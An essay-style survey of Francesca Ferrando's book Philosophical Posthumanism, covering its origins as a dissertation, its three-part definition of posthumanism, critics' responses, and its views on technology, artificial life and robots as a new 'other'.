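# Francesca Ferrando's "Philosophical Posthumanism" (2019): its arguments and reception

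## The book, its origins and its use in teaching

*Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019) is a monograph by the philosopher Francesca Ferrando on what the word "human" has meant, whom and what it has left out, and how philosophy might go on once humans no longer stand at its centre. Posthumanism is the family of views that addresses these questions. Following the scholar Andy Miah, Ferrando takes the "post" to mean starting from what a human-centred picture of the world has omitted. A posthumanist in this sense need not think that anyone is leaving human biology behind, although the name can mislead newcomers into expecting a forecast that machines or improved people will replace us. Ferrando also speculates about the future of the species, but makes that speculation depend on this critique of human-centred thinking.

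Ferrando teaches philosophy in the Liberal Studies programme at New York University and founded the Global Posthuman Network. Gaspar Cardiel (2025), in *Para un panorama del posthumanismo*, counts Ferrando among the field's major contributors and popularisers. Ferrando takes on both roles in the book, sorting out a crowded field and then defending a position within it, a "philosophy of mediation" that relates opposed views to one another without choosing between them.

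### Where posthumanism came from

Ferrando places the beginnings of posthumanism within postmodernism, a late twentieth-century movement in philosophy and literary theory that distrusted universal claims about reason, progress and human nature. In 1977 the literary theorist Ihab Hassan published an essay in *The Georgia Review* called "Prometheus as Performer: Toward a Posthumanist Culture?" Ten years later, in *The Postmodern Turn*, he described a vast will in the Western world to unsettle and resettle its codes, canons and beliefs, and asked whether it hinted at a "post-humanism".

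Much of the substance came from feminist, black, gay and lesbian and postcolonial theorists, along with disability activists, who had political reasons to distrust the old idea of the human. From the late 1960s, they argued that the supposedly neutral subject of Western philosophy was really one particular kind of person. Ferrando considers posthumanists still indebted to them, and holds that nobody can sensibly announce something that comes after the human before hearing from those whom the old idea excluded.

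Two later texts gave the field its best-known images. Donna Haraway's "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) used the cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine, to represent everyone. If we are all hybrids already, the borders between human, animal and machine were never as firm as they looked. Katherine Hayles, in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), criticised writers on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) for accounts in which the body hardly matters. Ferrando makes Hayles's book central to "critical posthumanism", which grew up in literary criticism, and Haraway's essay central to "cultural posthumanism", which grew up in cultural studies. "Philosophical posthumanism" developed out of both around the turn of the century. Its practitioners re-examine each branch of philosophy to find where earlier thinkers assumed that humans come first.

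Ferrando's genealogy of posthumanism, which runs from Hassan through Haraway and Hayles, is reasonable but not the only one available. Herbrechter (2024), in *Un Learning to Be Human*, also credits Hayles with opening up the critique of cybernetics and the question of disembodiment. But he thinks scholars have unfairly neglected Elaine Graham's *Representing the Post/Human* (2002), and he traces critical posthumanism's characteristic way of reading to what he calls the "Cardiff School".

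### Sorting posthumanism from its neighbours

Ferrando first mapped the field in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, a 2013 article in the journal *Existenz*. Writers had begun to use "posthuman" for several movements that disagree with one another, which confused both experts and general readers. To clear this up, Ferrando asks where each movement came from.

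Transhumanists want to use technology to improve or surpass the human, by means such as regenerative medicine, radical life extension or the uploading of minds to computers. Ferrando finds the closest early statement of this outlook in a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, and traces its deeper roots to the Enlightenment, whose commitment to reason and progress transhumanists keep. Ferrando therefore calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism". Libertarian transhumanists trust the free market to protect a right to enhancement, while democratic transhumanists want equal access to enhancement. Extropians, who follow principles set out by Max More, emphasize perpetual progress and self-transformation. Some transhumanists also use "posthuman" for the radically altered beings that people may one day become, and this second sense causes much of the confusion about the word.

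Posthumanists share transhumanists' interest in technology and their view that the human is not fixed, but posthumanism developed from postmodern criticism of humanism. In Ferrando's example of the difference this makes, a posthumanist can take human migration into space seriously but cannot support space "colonization", a notion common in transhumanist writing, because posthumanism comes partly from postcolonial thought.

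Antihumanism is more closely related to posthumanism, and Ferrando traces both to postmodernism. It is the twentieth-century critique, following Nietzsche and Foucault, of "Man" as the foundation of thought. Ferrando does not join antihumanists in accepting the "death of Man" that Foucault announced, for two reasons. Declaring Man dead relies on a strict opposition between dead and alive, the kind of opposition posthumanists want to loosen. Old assumptions about human rank also don't disappear because a philosopher has declared them finished. Ferrando therefore feels closer to Jacques Derrida, who deconstructed inherited concepts from within.

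Sorting the movements by ancestry clarifies the vocabulary, but it is less clear that it can show which movement is right. Ferrando argues in the 2013 article that transhumanism's intellectual roots place lasting restrictions on it, but a transhumanist could accept this history and deny that anything is wrong with it. Her criticism depends more on a further charge, that transhumanists talk about "the human" in general and seldom ask which people that word used to exclude, such as women or slaves. Readers can check this charge against transhumanist texts. On Ferrando's own description, it fits the democratic transhumanists less well than the others, since they already worry about who will be able to afford enhancement.

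### From dissertation to book

Ferrando wrote the first version of *Philosophical Posthumanism* in English, as a doctoral dissertation at Roma Tre University titled *The Posthuman*. According to a bibliographic note in the Russian edition (2022), the dissertation won the Sainati prize, an Italian philosophy award, in 2014, and ETS published the Italian book, *Il Postumanesimo filosofico e le sue alterità*, in 2016. Bloomsbury published the English edition in 2019 and a paperback in June 2020. Steinbuch (2020), in *Francesca Ferrando. Philosophical Posthumanism*, calls the English edition "an expanded and updated translation" of the Italian book. Bakosova (2021), in *Francesca Ferrando*, describes the book as the product of ten years' thinking.

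Rosi Braidotti, the philosopher whose version of posthumanism is nearest to Ferrando's, wrote the preface. She had also written an introduction to the earlier Italian book; Henry (2017) discusses it in *F. Ferrando, Il Postumanesimo filosofico e le sue alterità*. In the English preface, Braidotti admires what she calls Ferrando's "exuberant excess", a way of piling up concepts and stretching them to their limits. She also admits that the book's openness to every kind of otherness sometimes makes it hard to read.

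Three questions organise both the dissertation and the 2019 book, and the contents pages show where the text grew.

| Guiding question | Dissertation | 2019 book |
|---|---|---|
| What is philosophical posthumanism? | Sections 1–7 | Part One, chapters 1–10 |
| Of which "human" is the posthuman a "post"? | Sections 8–15 | Part Two, chapters 11–18 |
| Have humans always been posthuman? | Sections 16–23 | Part Three, chapters 19–30 |

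Part Two's eight chapters match the eight old sections almost one for one, from the meaning of the hyphen in "post-human" to the Latin word *humanitas* and the biological label *Homo sapiens*. In Part One, a single section on transhumanism became four chapters. Part Three grew most, gaining chapters on bioethics, human enhancement and the Anthropocene, the informal name for the present period in which human activity alters the whole planet. Artificial life, formerly a subsection, became a chapter. Ferrando also extended the discussion of new materialisms, a group of feminist theories that treat matter as active, to object-oriented ontology, a school that gives human and nonhuman things equal status.

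The dissertation also had an empirical half, which has no chapter in the book. Between October 2010 and January 2011, Ferrando worked at the University of Reading with Kevin Warwick, an engineer known for his "Cyborg" experiments. More than a hundred students and researchers there answered a questionnaire on gender and artificial intelligence. Ferrando wanted to know how far gender and other human differences shape the design of intelligent machines, and feared that people might treat AI as a new "other" and define the "real" human against it. The dissertation's appendix on posthumanist research methods has no chapter of its own in the book either. The book is thus more purely philosophical than the dissertation, and it is also more concerned with ethics. In the dissertation's introduction, Ferrando promised a contribution on "ontological and epistemological grounds", that is, about what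 exists and how we know it, and the same sentence in the book adds ethics.

### Thirty chapters and a list of questions

The book has thirty chapters, as shown in both the Russian edition's contents list and the English list on posthumanism.in's *About Philosophical Posthumanism*. Corrigan, in *Francesca Ferrando, Philosophical Posthumanism*, also counts thirty, but Kilbourn, in *Francesca Ferrando, Philosophical Posthumanism*, counts twenty-nine. Ferrando numbered the chapters continuously across the three parts to show that the three questions are loose guides and that the argument does not stop at the end of a part.

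In Part One, Ferrando traces the history of posthumanism from Martin Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism" (1947) and distinguishes it from related schools of thought. Part Two examines the idea of the human that posthumanists want to move beyond. Ferrando argues that being human has worked less as a fixed essence than as a status that people in power have granted to some and withheld from others. Part Three covers life, knowledge and matter, and ends with the multiverse, the hypothesis that our universe is one of many. Ferrando answers yes to the question in its title, whether humans have always been posthuman, because a human being is never a self-contained agent and exists only within a network of material things and meanings.

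Ferrando places a "Navigational Tool: A Glossary of Questions" before the first chapter. It fills eleven pages in the English edition and lists the questions that the chapters answer, in order and without definitions. The list in the Russian edition has more than 230 entries, over half of them in Part Three. They range from plain questions like "What is CRISPR?" (a gene-editing technique) to much stranger ones, such as whether the internet is alive. Each question appears again in italics where Ferrando addresses it.

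In Chapter 2, for example, Ferrando asks, "When was the term 'posthuman' coined?" and answers that the word first appeared in postmodern literature and that Hassan, in the 1977 essay, was "among the first to use it". Ferrando then quotes Hassan's later book and picks out the ideas that would matter to later posthumanists, including his wish for a more inclusive idea of the human. The answer gives an approximate date and an early user of the word but leaves open who coined it. It is still more accurate than Ferrando's dissertation, which dated the coinage to 1987.

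Each of the three parts ends with a short interlude. Steinbuch explains that the interludes summarise what has been covered and introduce what comes next. The glossary lists only one question for the second interlude. It repeats the guiding question of Part Two, which Ferrando can now answer after eight chapters of history. Talovic, in *Towards the Posthuman Here and Now*, compares reading the book to a relaxed web search, which seems fair, since it is easy to dip into for one topic. But a reader who does so will miss how much Part Three relies on Part Two.

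### Recommendations, syllabuses and translations

Reviewers have praised the book's value for teaching more consistently than any other aspect of it. Kilbourn thinks the questions make it especially useful for introductory courses on posthumanist theory. Thomas, in *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, calls it an excellent introduction for students and likes the short chapters, though he adds that Ferrando explains things so clearly that the reader can tell when a concept is itself imprecise. The strongest praise is in Debashish Banerji's review in *Sophia*, *Posthuman Perspectivism and Technologies of the Self* (2019), which calls the book "perfect as a textbook" for college and university students.

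Some of this praise comes from people connected to Ferrando. *Traditions of Yoga in Existential Posthuman Praxis* (Banerji, 2021) lists Banerji as a board member of the network that Ferrando founded. In the acknowledgements, Ferrando thanks Steinbuch, who reviewed the book, and Warwick, David Roden and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who endorsed it. Such connections are normal enough in a small field and do not make the praise wrong. The extracts that posthumanism.in prints from *AI & Society* and *Popular Inquiry* share most of a sentence, so they probably come from the same reviewer, and there may be fewer separate reviewers than the publicity suggests. The recommendations from Kilbourn and Thomas deserve more weight, since neither appears in the acknowledgements and Thomas also makes serious criticisms.

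The book has been recommended as a textbook, but there is little evidence that teachers have assigned it. Delio and Theiner's *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and the New Materialisms* (2021) is the syllabus of a seminar that met at Villanova University in autumn 2020, a year after the book came out. It lists Ferrando's 2013 article, rather than the book, as reading for the first class, and the course description borrows heavily from the article's abstract. For the required books, Delio and Theiner chose Hayles and a transhumanist anthology. At John Cabot University in Rome, Sorgner's *Posthuman Studies* (2021) covers much the same ground as Ferrando's book. Sorgner had endorsed the book, but the set textbook is a collection that he co-edited. These two courses, at least, make more use of Ferrando's classification of the field than of the book.

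The book is much more firmly linked to Ferrando's own teaching, though mostly because the teaching shaped the book. Ferrando's teaching page, *Academic Courses*, lists an undergraduate course at New York University, "From Humanism to Posthumanism", which began in spring 2015, four years before the English edition. Students read Darwin, Nietzsche and Heidegger, compare posthumanism with transhumanism and antihumanism, and then debate human enhancement in workshops. The course resembles a short version of the book. In the acknowledgements, Ferrando credits students with teaching their professor how to talk clearly about the posthuman, and calls their responses the most valuable contribution to the writing. Ferrando has also made a free online course, available on YouTube and the Open University's OpenLearn site, with six short lessons, three of them on the parts of the book's definition of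 posthumanism.

Translations also suggest some demand for the book. The Higher School of Economics publishing house in Moscow printed 1,000 copies of Dmitry Kralechkin's Russian translation in 2022. Materia Oscura, in Segovia, published the Spanish version, *Posthumanismo filosófico*, in 2023, and Gaspar Cardiel has reviewed it. Wikipedia's article *Francesca Ferrando* also lists a Korean edition, though a Wikipedia listing is weaker evidence than a copyright page or a review.

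## The three-part definition of posthumanism

Early in the book, Ferrando defines philosophical posthumanism as a post-humanism, a post-anthropocentrism and a post-dualism. Post-humanism, with the hyphen, is the view that the human is plural and has no single universal model. Post-anthropocentrism is the view that humans are not the centre or summit of the living world. Post-dualism is the rejection of rigid pairs, such as human/animal or mind/body, that rank one side above the other. Ferrando also calls the approach ethical and "onto-epistemological", a term for the view that what exists and how we know it are inseparable.

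The order of the elements follows from Ferrando's view that excluded humans must be heard first. In the dissertation, Ferrando criticizes theorists who embrace "exotic" others, such as robots and aliens, while ignoring feminism and the study of race.

### Post-humanism: "human" as a verb

The first element is a critique of "Man", the supposedly universal figure whom Western philosophers took as their subject. Haraway said that gender is a verb, not a noun. Ferrando makes the same claim about the human and calls the process "humanizing". The parallel rests on the historical point that the people with the power to fix gender roles also had the power to say who was human.

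Ferrando borrows one idea from each of three feminist philosophers. Simone de Beauvoir wrote that one is not born a woman but becomes one. In Ferrando's version, one becomes human too, through experience, socialization and the acceptance or refusal of norms. Luce Irigaray argued that Western thinkers had treated woman as a concave mirror, an emptiness in which men could see themselves. Ferrando thinks they used the "inhuman" and the "subhuman" in the same way, and defined the human by what it was not. Judith Butler described gender as a repeated performance that produces the identity it seems to express. Ferrando concludes that "as gender is gendering, human is humanizing", a line Steinbuch quotes.

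Steinbuch suggests that patriarchy works by intimidation in the West but through face and the shame of disobedience in China, so a critique of "the human" modelled on Western feminism may not apply there. He doesn't hold this against Ferrando, though the point is awkward for a theory that distrusts universal models.

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben offered an earlier, rival account in *The Open* (2002). He described an "anthropological machine", a set of mirrors in which man sees himself with the features of an ape and must recognise himself in something non-human to be human. Ferrando thinks Agamben asks the right question but objects to his answer on three grounds. First, he sets the human against the animal, where Ferrando sees a hierarchy with women, non-white people, queer people and so-called freaks ranked in between. Second, he writes "man" for "human" and never mentions the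 exclusion of women, decades after feminists had criticised that usage. Third, "machine" suggests something that runs by itself and so obscures who did the excluding, whereas "humanizing" at least raises the question of who is doing it to whom.

In the same discussion, however, Ferrando agrees with Foucault that power is a strategy at work throughout a society and not the property of one group. If so, the question "who?" may have no neat answer, and Agamben's metaphor is less misleading than Ferrando suggests.

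The dissertation supplies much of the history behind the ladder. South Carolina's "Negro Act" of 1740 reclassified slaves as personal chattels and made it lawful to kill a slave who, when stopped away from home, struck a white person. In Gregory Stanton's eight-stage model of genocide, a society begins by sorting people into "us and them", denies the victims' humanity at the third stage and reaches mass killing at the seventh. Two other cases fit the us-and-them pattern less well. People exhibited as "freaks" were plainly born to human parents, so audiences could not treat them simply as outsiders. European courts executed roughly sixty thousand people for witchcraft, most of them women, because they supposedly had superhuman powers.

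Ferrando finds the same habits in science. In 1758 the Swedish botanist Carl Linnaeus named our species *Homo sapiens* and classed humans with apes and monkeys, which scandalised religious authorities. But he also divided humanity by continent and skin colour, and wrote that Europeans were governed by laws and Africans by caprice. He named mammals after the breast, although only females use it to feed their young and a name meaning "the hairy ones" would have worked as well. The historian Londa Schiebinger pointed out that Linnaeus thus used a female trait to tie humans to other animals, and wisdom, which his contemporaries associated with men, to separate them from other primates.

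Ferrando wants posthumanists to criticise the official tradition and also to ask how excluded people understood their own humanity, since criticism alone would keep the tradition at the centre of attention. Few of these people left official records, so Ferrando recommends sources such as oral history and the spirituals that American slaves sang.

In the dissertation, Ferrando concludes only that the Latin roots of the word "human" and Linnaeus's work "may partially account" for later exclusions. The book also makes a much stronger claim, that the whole human "project" took shape through the construction of others. Wirtz (2021), in *The Hidden Religious Dimension of Posthumanism*, a friendly commentary, challenges the stronger claim. Wirtz agrees that every concept leaves something out, and that European and American societies denied full humanity to women, slaves and many others. But these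 societies may have misapplied an ideal that should have included these people from the start. If so, humanists can correct the mistake, and critics who reject the ideal lose their basis for calling the exclusions wrong.

Wirtz's best evidence comes from law, where campaigners for women, for people of colour and against colonial rule all appealed to rights that belong to every human being. He knows that some critics regard human rights as a tool of Western domination, but still thinks individuals need them to limit what states may do. He would keep human rights and create separate rights for animals and robots.

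Some of Ferrando's own material supports Wirtz. The Roman playwright Terence, who came to Rome from Carthage as a slave, had a character say that nothing human is foreign to him, and Ferrando admits that Terence's idea of the human did not depend on exclusion. Ferrando also notes in a footnote that the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva, whose thought has much in common with posthumanism, turns to humanist politics when she speaks for people still not recognized as human. These examples suggest that exclusion is a common use of the concept rather than part of its meaning. Ferrando's history is still valuable on this reading, because it shows how often people made the "mistake" and how much those in power gained from it.

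### Post-anthropocentrism: the argument from the Anthropocene

The second element, post-anthropocentrism, extends the criticism from ranking some humans above others to ranking humans above other species. Kilbourn notes the image Ferrando uses to connect the two. In this image, post-humanism is a "symphony" of human voices that earlier ideas of humanity had silenced, and post-anthropocentrism adds the voices of nonhumans, or rather their silence, since human activity is now causing a sixth mass extinction.

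*The Party of the Anthropocene* (Ferrando, 2016) gives a fuller argument, interspersed with a satirical story. The story is set at a party "organized by humans for humans", where robots watch without judging. One guest smashes the last lobster on Earth, sucks one claw and throws the rest away. Another cuts down the last cherry tree because the pits stick to his shoes.

Ferrando's argument starts from the fact that humans evolved along with their surroundings and cannot live without the food and oxygen the planet provides. They therefore live on it much as bacteria live on a human body, but most societies behave like parasites and benefit at their host's expense. Ferrando traces this behaviour to a picture of the human as self-sufficient, which encourages people to see the rest of the world as stock for their use. "There is no Anthropocene without anthropocentrism," Ferrando writes, so producing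 less and recycling more will not be enough unless people also change how they think of themselves.

Ferrando does not blame all humans equally for the ecological crisis. Many people never shared in the benefits of the activities that caused it, and poorer regions have done less of the damage but are more exposed to its effects. In the Campania region of Italy, for example, the local mafia illegally dumped toxic waste, and deaths from liver and lung cancer rose. The first element of the definition limits the second here, because a posthumanist who blamed "humanity" for the crisis would be bringing back the idea of a universal human.

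The case for dependence is strong, but the diagnosis is weaker. Much of the damage Ferrando describes, including rising cancer rates, is to people. A thoroughly human-centred reader could accept this whole account and decide to look after the planet for humanity's sake. The history also poses a problem. *Beyond Posthuman Theory* (Ferrando, 2021), a reply to four commentators on the book, traces the treatment of nature as raw material to the Industrial Revolution. Before that, a single storm could destroy a year's crops, and farmers had no sense of full control. On this account, the machines came before the feeling of mastery, so a change of outlook might achieve less than Ferrando hopes.

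Another problem, which Ferrando raises early in the book, is that posthumanists are human. Even people who try to avoid a human-centred position still pass on human ideas, in a human language, to other humans. Ferrando's answer draws on feminist theories of knowledge, whose proponents ask thinkers to state the position they speak from. A posthumanist can acknowledge a human standpoint without placing it above every other. Kilbourn finds a further irony in the fact that no other species seems to be in a position to give up its own privilege.

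Thomas asks what this answer achieves. Post-anthropocentrism might be an ethical ideal, that people should consider the interests of other species, or a claim that people can know the world from a nonhuman point of view. Ferrando writes of hearing the messages of other species, which "may not be verbal or intellective but they are still very clear". Thomas takes this mainly as an ethical claim, and objects that it is not at all clear what action this requires. The ethical reading is easier to defend, because someone who admits to a human standpoint can still give weight to a lobster's interests without knowing what being a lobster is like.

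Wirtz worries that posthumanists will overlook what is distinctive about humans. He argues that people can't take responsibility for the Anthropocene unless they understand the abilities that produced it, above all language and the organisation of work. Ferrando can accept most of this, because post-anthropocentrism rules out human superiority, and a species can be unusual, even unusually dangerous, without being superior.

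### Post-dualism: what the third element adds

Braidotti's posthumanism already combined the first two elements, and Talovic identifies the third as Ferrando's addition. Ferrando explains why it is needed in *Riflessioni aperte sul Postumanesimo Filosofico*, a short Italian statement of the theory. A society might overcome racism, sexism and even anthropocentrism, but if its members still thought in rigid pairs, they would find someone new to look down on. Ferrando gives the example of robots, and a similar worry about AI lay behind the Reading questionnaire.

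The dissertation contains a better example, although Ferrando does not use it for this purpose. According to the historian Kathleen Kete, the Nazis abolished the line between humans and animals and created a new hierarchy that placed eagles, wolves and pigs above Poles and Jews. Weakening the special status of the human gave them a justification for killing. Anyone who wants to weaken the distinction between humans and animals therefore also needs a reason not to rank the beings on either side of it. Post-dualism is meant to provide that reason.

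Ferrando's disagreement with the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas illustrates the idea. Levinas based ethics on the encounter with another person's face, which carries a command not to kill and makes whoever sees it responsible for that person's life. Ferrando sees this as a better way of humanizing. Someone who used to think "I am human because the others are not" can instead think "I am human because I can recognize you as another human".

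But Levinas also insisted that the other person is *absolutely* other, because he feared that we erase other people when we understand them as versions of ourselves. Ferrando sees an absolute gap between self and other as one more rigid dualism. The book allows only relative and specific differences between beings that are partly formed by their relations with each other. As Steinbuch explains it, others stay distinct through this relation, which can include nonhumans. Levinas meant only human faces, but the dissertation extends the idea as far as the "face" of the planet, which astronauts have described seeing from space with a sense of revelation.

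Levinas's fear is not so easily answered, however, and Ferrando seems to share it. In the 2016 article, Ferrando criticises the political theorist Jane Bennett for proposing that we strategically describe nonhuman things in human terms, arguing that this reduces difference to sameness. If that is a danger with things, it is also a danger with people and animals. Ferrando does not say how close a relation can become before one side absorbs the other.

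#### Nietzsche's Übermensch

Friedrich Nietzsche is harder to place, because transhumanists, antihumanists and posthumanists have all found inspiration in his Übermensch, or "overhuman". In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche's prophet teaches that people must overcome the human, and that humans will seem to the overhuman as apes seem to humans, "a laughing stock or a painful embarrassment". Ferrando likes the related idea that a human being is a bridge and not a goal, since it treats the human as unfinished. But the sequence of ape, human and overhuman is a hierarchy, and a posthumanist who accepted it would only be replacing the human at the top with the overhuman.

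Steinbuch accepts this criticism, calling Nietzsche anthropocentric and "clearly hierarchist", but defends him on other grounds. In *Ecce Homo*, his late autobiography, Nietzsche asks who he is and also writes of "what I am today, where I am today". Ferrando wants posthumanists to ask much the same questions, adding "what am I?" and "where and when are we?" to the traditional "who am I?" Steinbuch also thinks Nietzsche fits in most easily as an early critic of the Anthropocene, because he urged his readers to remain faithful to the Earth and would have despised a plan to abandon it for another planet.

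The similarity between the questions is weak evidence, since a writer can ask where he stands and still think he stands above other people. Nietzsche's loyalty to the Earth is a better argument, but it brings him closer to environmentalism than to equality among species. Wirtz goes further than Ferrando in the other direction, placing Nietzsche closer to Renaissance humanism than to posthumanism, because he follows the philosopher Karl Jaspers in thinking that the idea of the overhuman completely separates man from animal.

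#### Does every pair rank its terms?

Wirtz doubts that dualism as such is the problem. Thinking in twos only divides a subject into two parts, and dividing it into three or twenty-three is not necessarily better. Some pairs rank one term above the other, but others are complementary or just opposites, so a critic has to examine each case. Ferrando's wording allows for this, since she writes of "confrontational" dualisms in her definition and "strict" ones elsewhere. But she gives no test for telling harmful pairs from harmless ones.

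Thomas thinks ethics needs such a test. He agrees that strict binaries can mislead, but thinks people must still recognise differences, such as between life and death, to make important moral judgements. He suspects that posthumanism has no foundation for its own ethical claims if no difference implies a ranking and no point of view is central. He recommends complexity theory, in which a researcher can draw provisional borders around a system while accepting that they are porous and that the system is part of larger systems. This seems compatible with much of what Ferrando wants, and it would let a posthumanist say where one thing ends and another begins, at least for a given purpose.

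Wirtz also suspects that posthumanism is itself a "hyper-dualism" that sets an exclusive, discriminatory humanism against an inclusive, relational posthumanism. Ferrando's dissertation partly answers this charge by explicitly rejecting the attitude "we are right, because they were wrong" and presenting posthumanism as a continuation of earlier thought. The 2016 article is less restrained. It calls for "a passage from humanism to post-humanism" and says that humanism may be no help in changing direction, while post-humanism can be the turning point. At least one hostile reader, Fatenkov, accepts the role of opponent in *The Test of Post-Humanism*, defending the heterosexual white man as the main adversary of posthumanist speculation.

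### Ferrando's reply, and the rats

In the 2021 reply, Ferrando briefly answers Wirtz on humanism, calling the humanist ideal that people should love and support one another "indeed precious". But the ideal often comes with a condition, which Ferrando sums up as "I respect you because you are human", whereas posthumanists want dignity for all beings.

This is a good answer to part of the objection. Even if humanists corrected every exclusion of women, slaves and foreigners, a respect that depended on being human would still leave out animals. But Wirtz had asked about the exclusion of *people*, and Ferrando does not say whether that was essential to the concept or a mistake. Ferrando also does not discuss human rights or Wirtz's proposal to add other rights beside them, and does not answer the points about harmless dualisms and the new dualism of humanism against posthumanism. Nor does the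 reply settle the questions raised by Thomas, who was not among the four commentators.

Ferrando then tells a related story. After the pandemic lockdown in New York, with many restaurants closed, rats moved into homes looking for food, and the city did not deal with the problem. Ferrando believed that rats have a right to exist but also had to think of the health of family and neighbours. As the infestation grew worse, the household decided to block the rats' entry points and put down poison, which Ferrando calls "an anthropocentric method". One day Ferrando and a rat looked at each other through a window, in what Ferrando describes as a "quasi-mystical moment of interspecies connection". Ferrando found no dead rats and hoped that the poison had not harmed any, but admits to having been unready for multispecies coexistence during an infestation.

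Ferrando concludes that theory and practice do not simply mirror each other, and that posthumanists need to discuss such cases openly. This is unusually candid for a published work of philosophy. It also concedes more than it may appear to, because Ferrando had said in the Italian statement that the separation of theory and practice was no longer sustainable.

It is not clear that the principle of "dignity for all beings" gave any practical guidance, so the story may not be one of a sound principle that proved hard to live by. A tenant cannot work out from the principle how to weigh a rat's life against the risk of disease, or whether it matters that one party is a rat and the other a child. Ferrando had to decide whose interests came first without help from the theory. Thomas had asked how ethics can work without firm distinctions, and in this case ethics could not work without them.

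## Technology, artificial intelligence and the boundaries of life

Intelligent machines raise much the same problem as the rats, since a society that stops ranking beings still has to decide how to treat them. But Ferrando warns in the opening chapter that a posthumanism concerned only with technology would be "a classist and techno-centric academic movement", because much of the world's population still struggles to survive. Technology matters to the book because humans and their tools have developed together, a process that Hayles calls "technogenesis". Most transhumanists accept this too, so Ferrando disagrees with them about what technology is and what people should want from it.

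### Technology as a way of revealing

Ferrando's account of technology starts from Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology" (1953). Heidegger thought technology was more than a set of tools. He connected the Greek word *technē* with *poiēsis*, the bringing forth of something new, and with *epistēmē*, or knowledge. On this view, technology is a "way of revealing" because it affects how the world appears to people as well as what they can do in it.

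Modern technology also reveals the world, but in a narrow way. People who think in its terms see a stretch of land as a coal-mining district and its soil as a mineral deposit. Heidegger called nature seen like this "standing-reserve", meaning stock kept ready for use, and he called the outlook "Enframing". It worried him more than lethal machines did, because he thought people who see everything as stock would end up seeing themselves that way and forget that the world could appear differently.

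The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that modern technologists, despite their talk of usefulness and profit, are pursuing an old religious dream of salvation. Ferrando suggests in the dissertation that transhumanists are a good target for this criticism, and adds that technology has enchanted them. Though mostly secular, they expect technology to deliver better people, better societies and something close to immortality. The resemblance to religion is real, but it does not show that any of these hopes is false or undesirable.

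Ferrando makes a more specific criticism of "Primo Posthuman", a future body designed by the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. In a table comparing the two, Vita-More describes the human body as having "legacy genes" and "restricted" gender and wearing out, while Primo is ageless, upgradable and able to change gender. The table does not mention race. Ferrando objects that this human body belongs to nobody in particular and has no history. Vita-More treats it as an outfit that the mind can swap for a better one, which revives Descartes's division between mind and body. Ferrando finds the same division in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that our bodies will become "morphable projections of our intelligence".

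Ferrando also raises a political objection in the book, quoted by Thomas, that some humans would redesign the global ecosystem according to their own culture's notions of "happiness" and "paradise". One likely target is the philosopher David Pearce, whom Ferrando criticises in the dissertation for wanting to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. It is fair to ask who gave Pearce the authority to make such changes, but a philosopher who wants people to stop putting themselves first can't easily dismiss him, because he takes the pain of wild animals more seriously than most environmentalists do. Ferrando does not dismiss transhumanism as a whole, and says its "deep and visionary reflection on technology" deserves to be cherished.

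Ferrando's alternative is "eco-technology", explained in the chapter on artificial life (translated into Polish as *Sztuczne życie*, 2025). A device begins as minerals and metals in the ground and returns to the Earth as waste, and Ferrando counts this whole cycle as part of the technology. A phone therefore includes the coltan, a metal ore, that miners dig in rebel-held parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, with severe effects on civilians, wildlife and national parks. It also includes toxic electronic waste and the orbital debris from the satellites it depends on. Ferrando concludes that progress for some humans must not come at the expense of other humans or of nonhumans. This is a sensible and quite demanding way to account for the harms of technology, but it doesn't establish which harms are acceptable, and few technologies would meet a standard that allowed none.

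### What counts as alive

Ferrando rejects replacing a human-centred view with one centred on living things, because the line around life is also hard to draw. Biologists have traditionally called something alive if it has most or all of seven features: organization, stable internal conditions, metabolism, reproduction, growth, adaptation and sensitivity. Viruses have some of these but no metabolism of their own, and they depend on the cells they infect. Animists see a soul or spirit in objects that a biologist would call inanimate, and small children often talk about objects as if they were alive. In the dissertation, Ferrando infers that people invented the notion of "life" to find their own place among other things, and that it varies between cultures and periods.

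Agamben explains that the Greeks had two words for life. *Zoē* was the bare fact of living, which animals, humans and gods have in common, and *bios* was the way of life of a person or group. Braidotti calls *zoē* "the poor half of a couple", with *bios* as the intelligent half. Ferrando agrees, and sees the old preference for *bios* in words such as "biology" and "bioethics". The etymology proves little, since biologists spend much of their time on bacteria and plants, which have only *zoē* in the Greek sense. Viruses and animism are better evidence, though they show only that the border between the living and the non-living is blurred. Ferrando admits that most adults today would confidently call a cat living and a book inanimate.

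#### Artificial life and embodiment

The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who coined the term "artificial life" in 1986, wanted to abstract the "logical form" of living systems from their material. He worked with cellular automata, grids of simple units that change state according to fixed rules, and thought that life might emerge in them as it had emerged from lifeless molecules. The feminist scholar Sarah Kember objected that he had reduced life to information, with "no stuff, no matter, no fleshy bodies". Ferrando sides with Kember and with Hayles, whose criticism of disembodied accounts of the mind informs this part of the book.

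Ferrando holds that life must have a body, but that the body need not be biological or even physical, and could be virtual. This concedes a lot to Langton, because a creature in one of his grids presumably has a virtual body. The remaining disagreement is that Ferrando will not treat a living pattern as separable from whatever it exists in.

Ferrando also cites Warwick and his colleague Slawomir Nasuto, who wrote in 2006 that AI researchers had come to find pure information processing inadequate during the 1990s. In their view, a satisfactory theory of intelligence needed a physical agent that interacts with its surroundings in real time. AI has since largely moved away from this approach. The most capable systems are now language models, which have no robot body and learn mainly from text and other data. Their success makes embodiment look much less necessary for intelligence than it did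 when Ferrando was writing, though it does not settle whether such a system is alive or has experiences.

"Biological AI", a machine body that contains living neurons, suits Ferrando's argument better, because anyone who thinks that organisms deserve rights and machines do not has to decide whether it is an organism or a machine.

### Robots as the new "other"

In her dissertation, Ferrando responds to the worry behind the Reading questionnaire, that AI will become the new "other", by proposing that people treat AI as a different type of intelligence and not judge it by how closely it resembles ours. Imanaka's commentary on Ferrando's book, *Capitalism in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2021), adds an example from Atanasoski and Vora's *Surrogate Humanity*. They argue that engineers design robots to take the place of the docile and apparently happy domestic servant, so the old hierarchy shapes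 the robots from the start.

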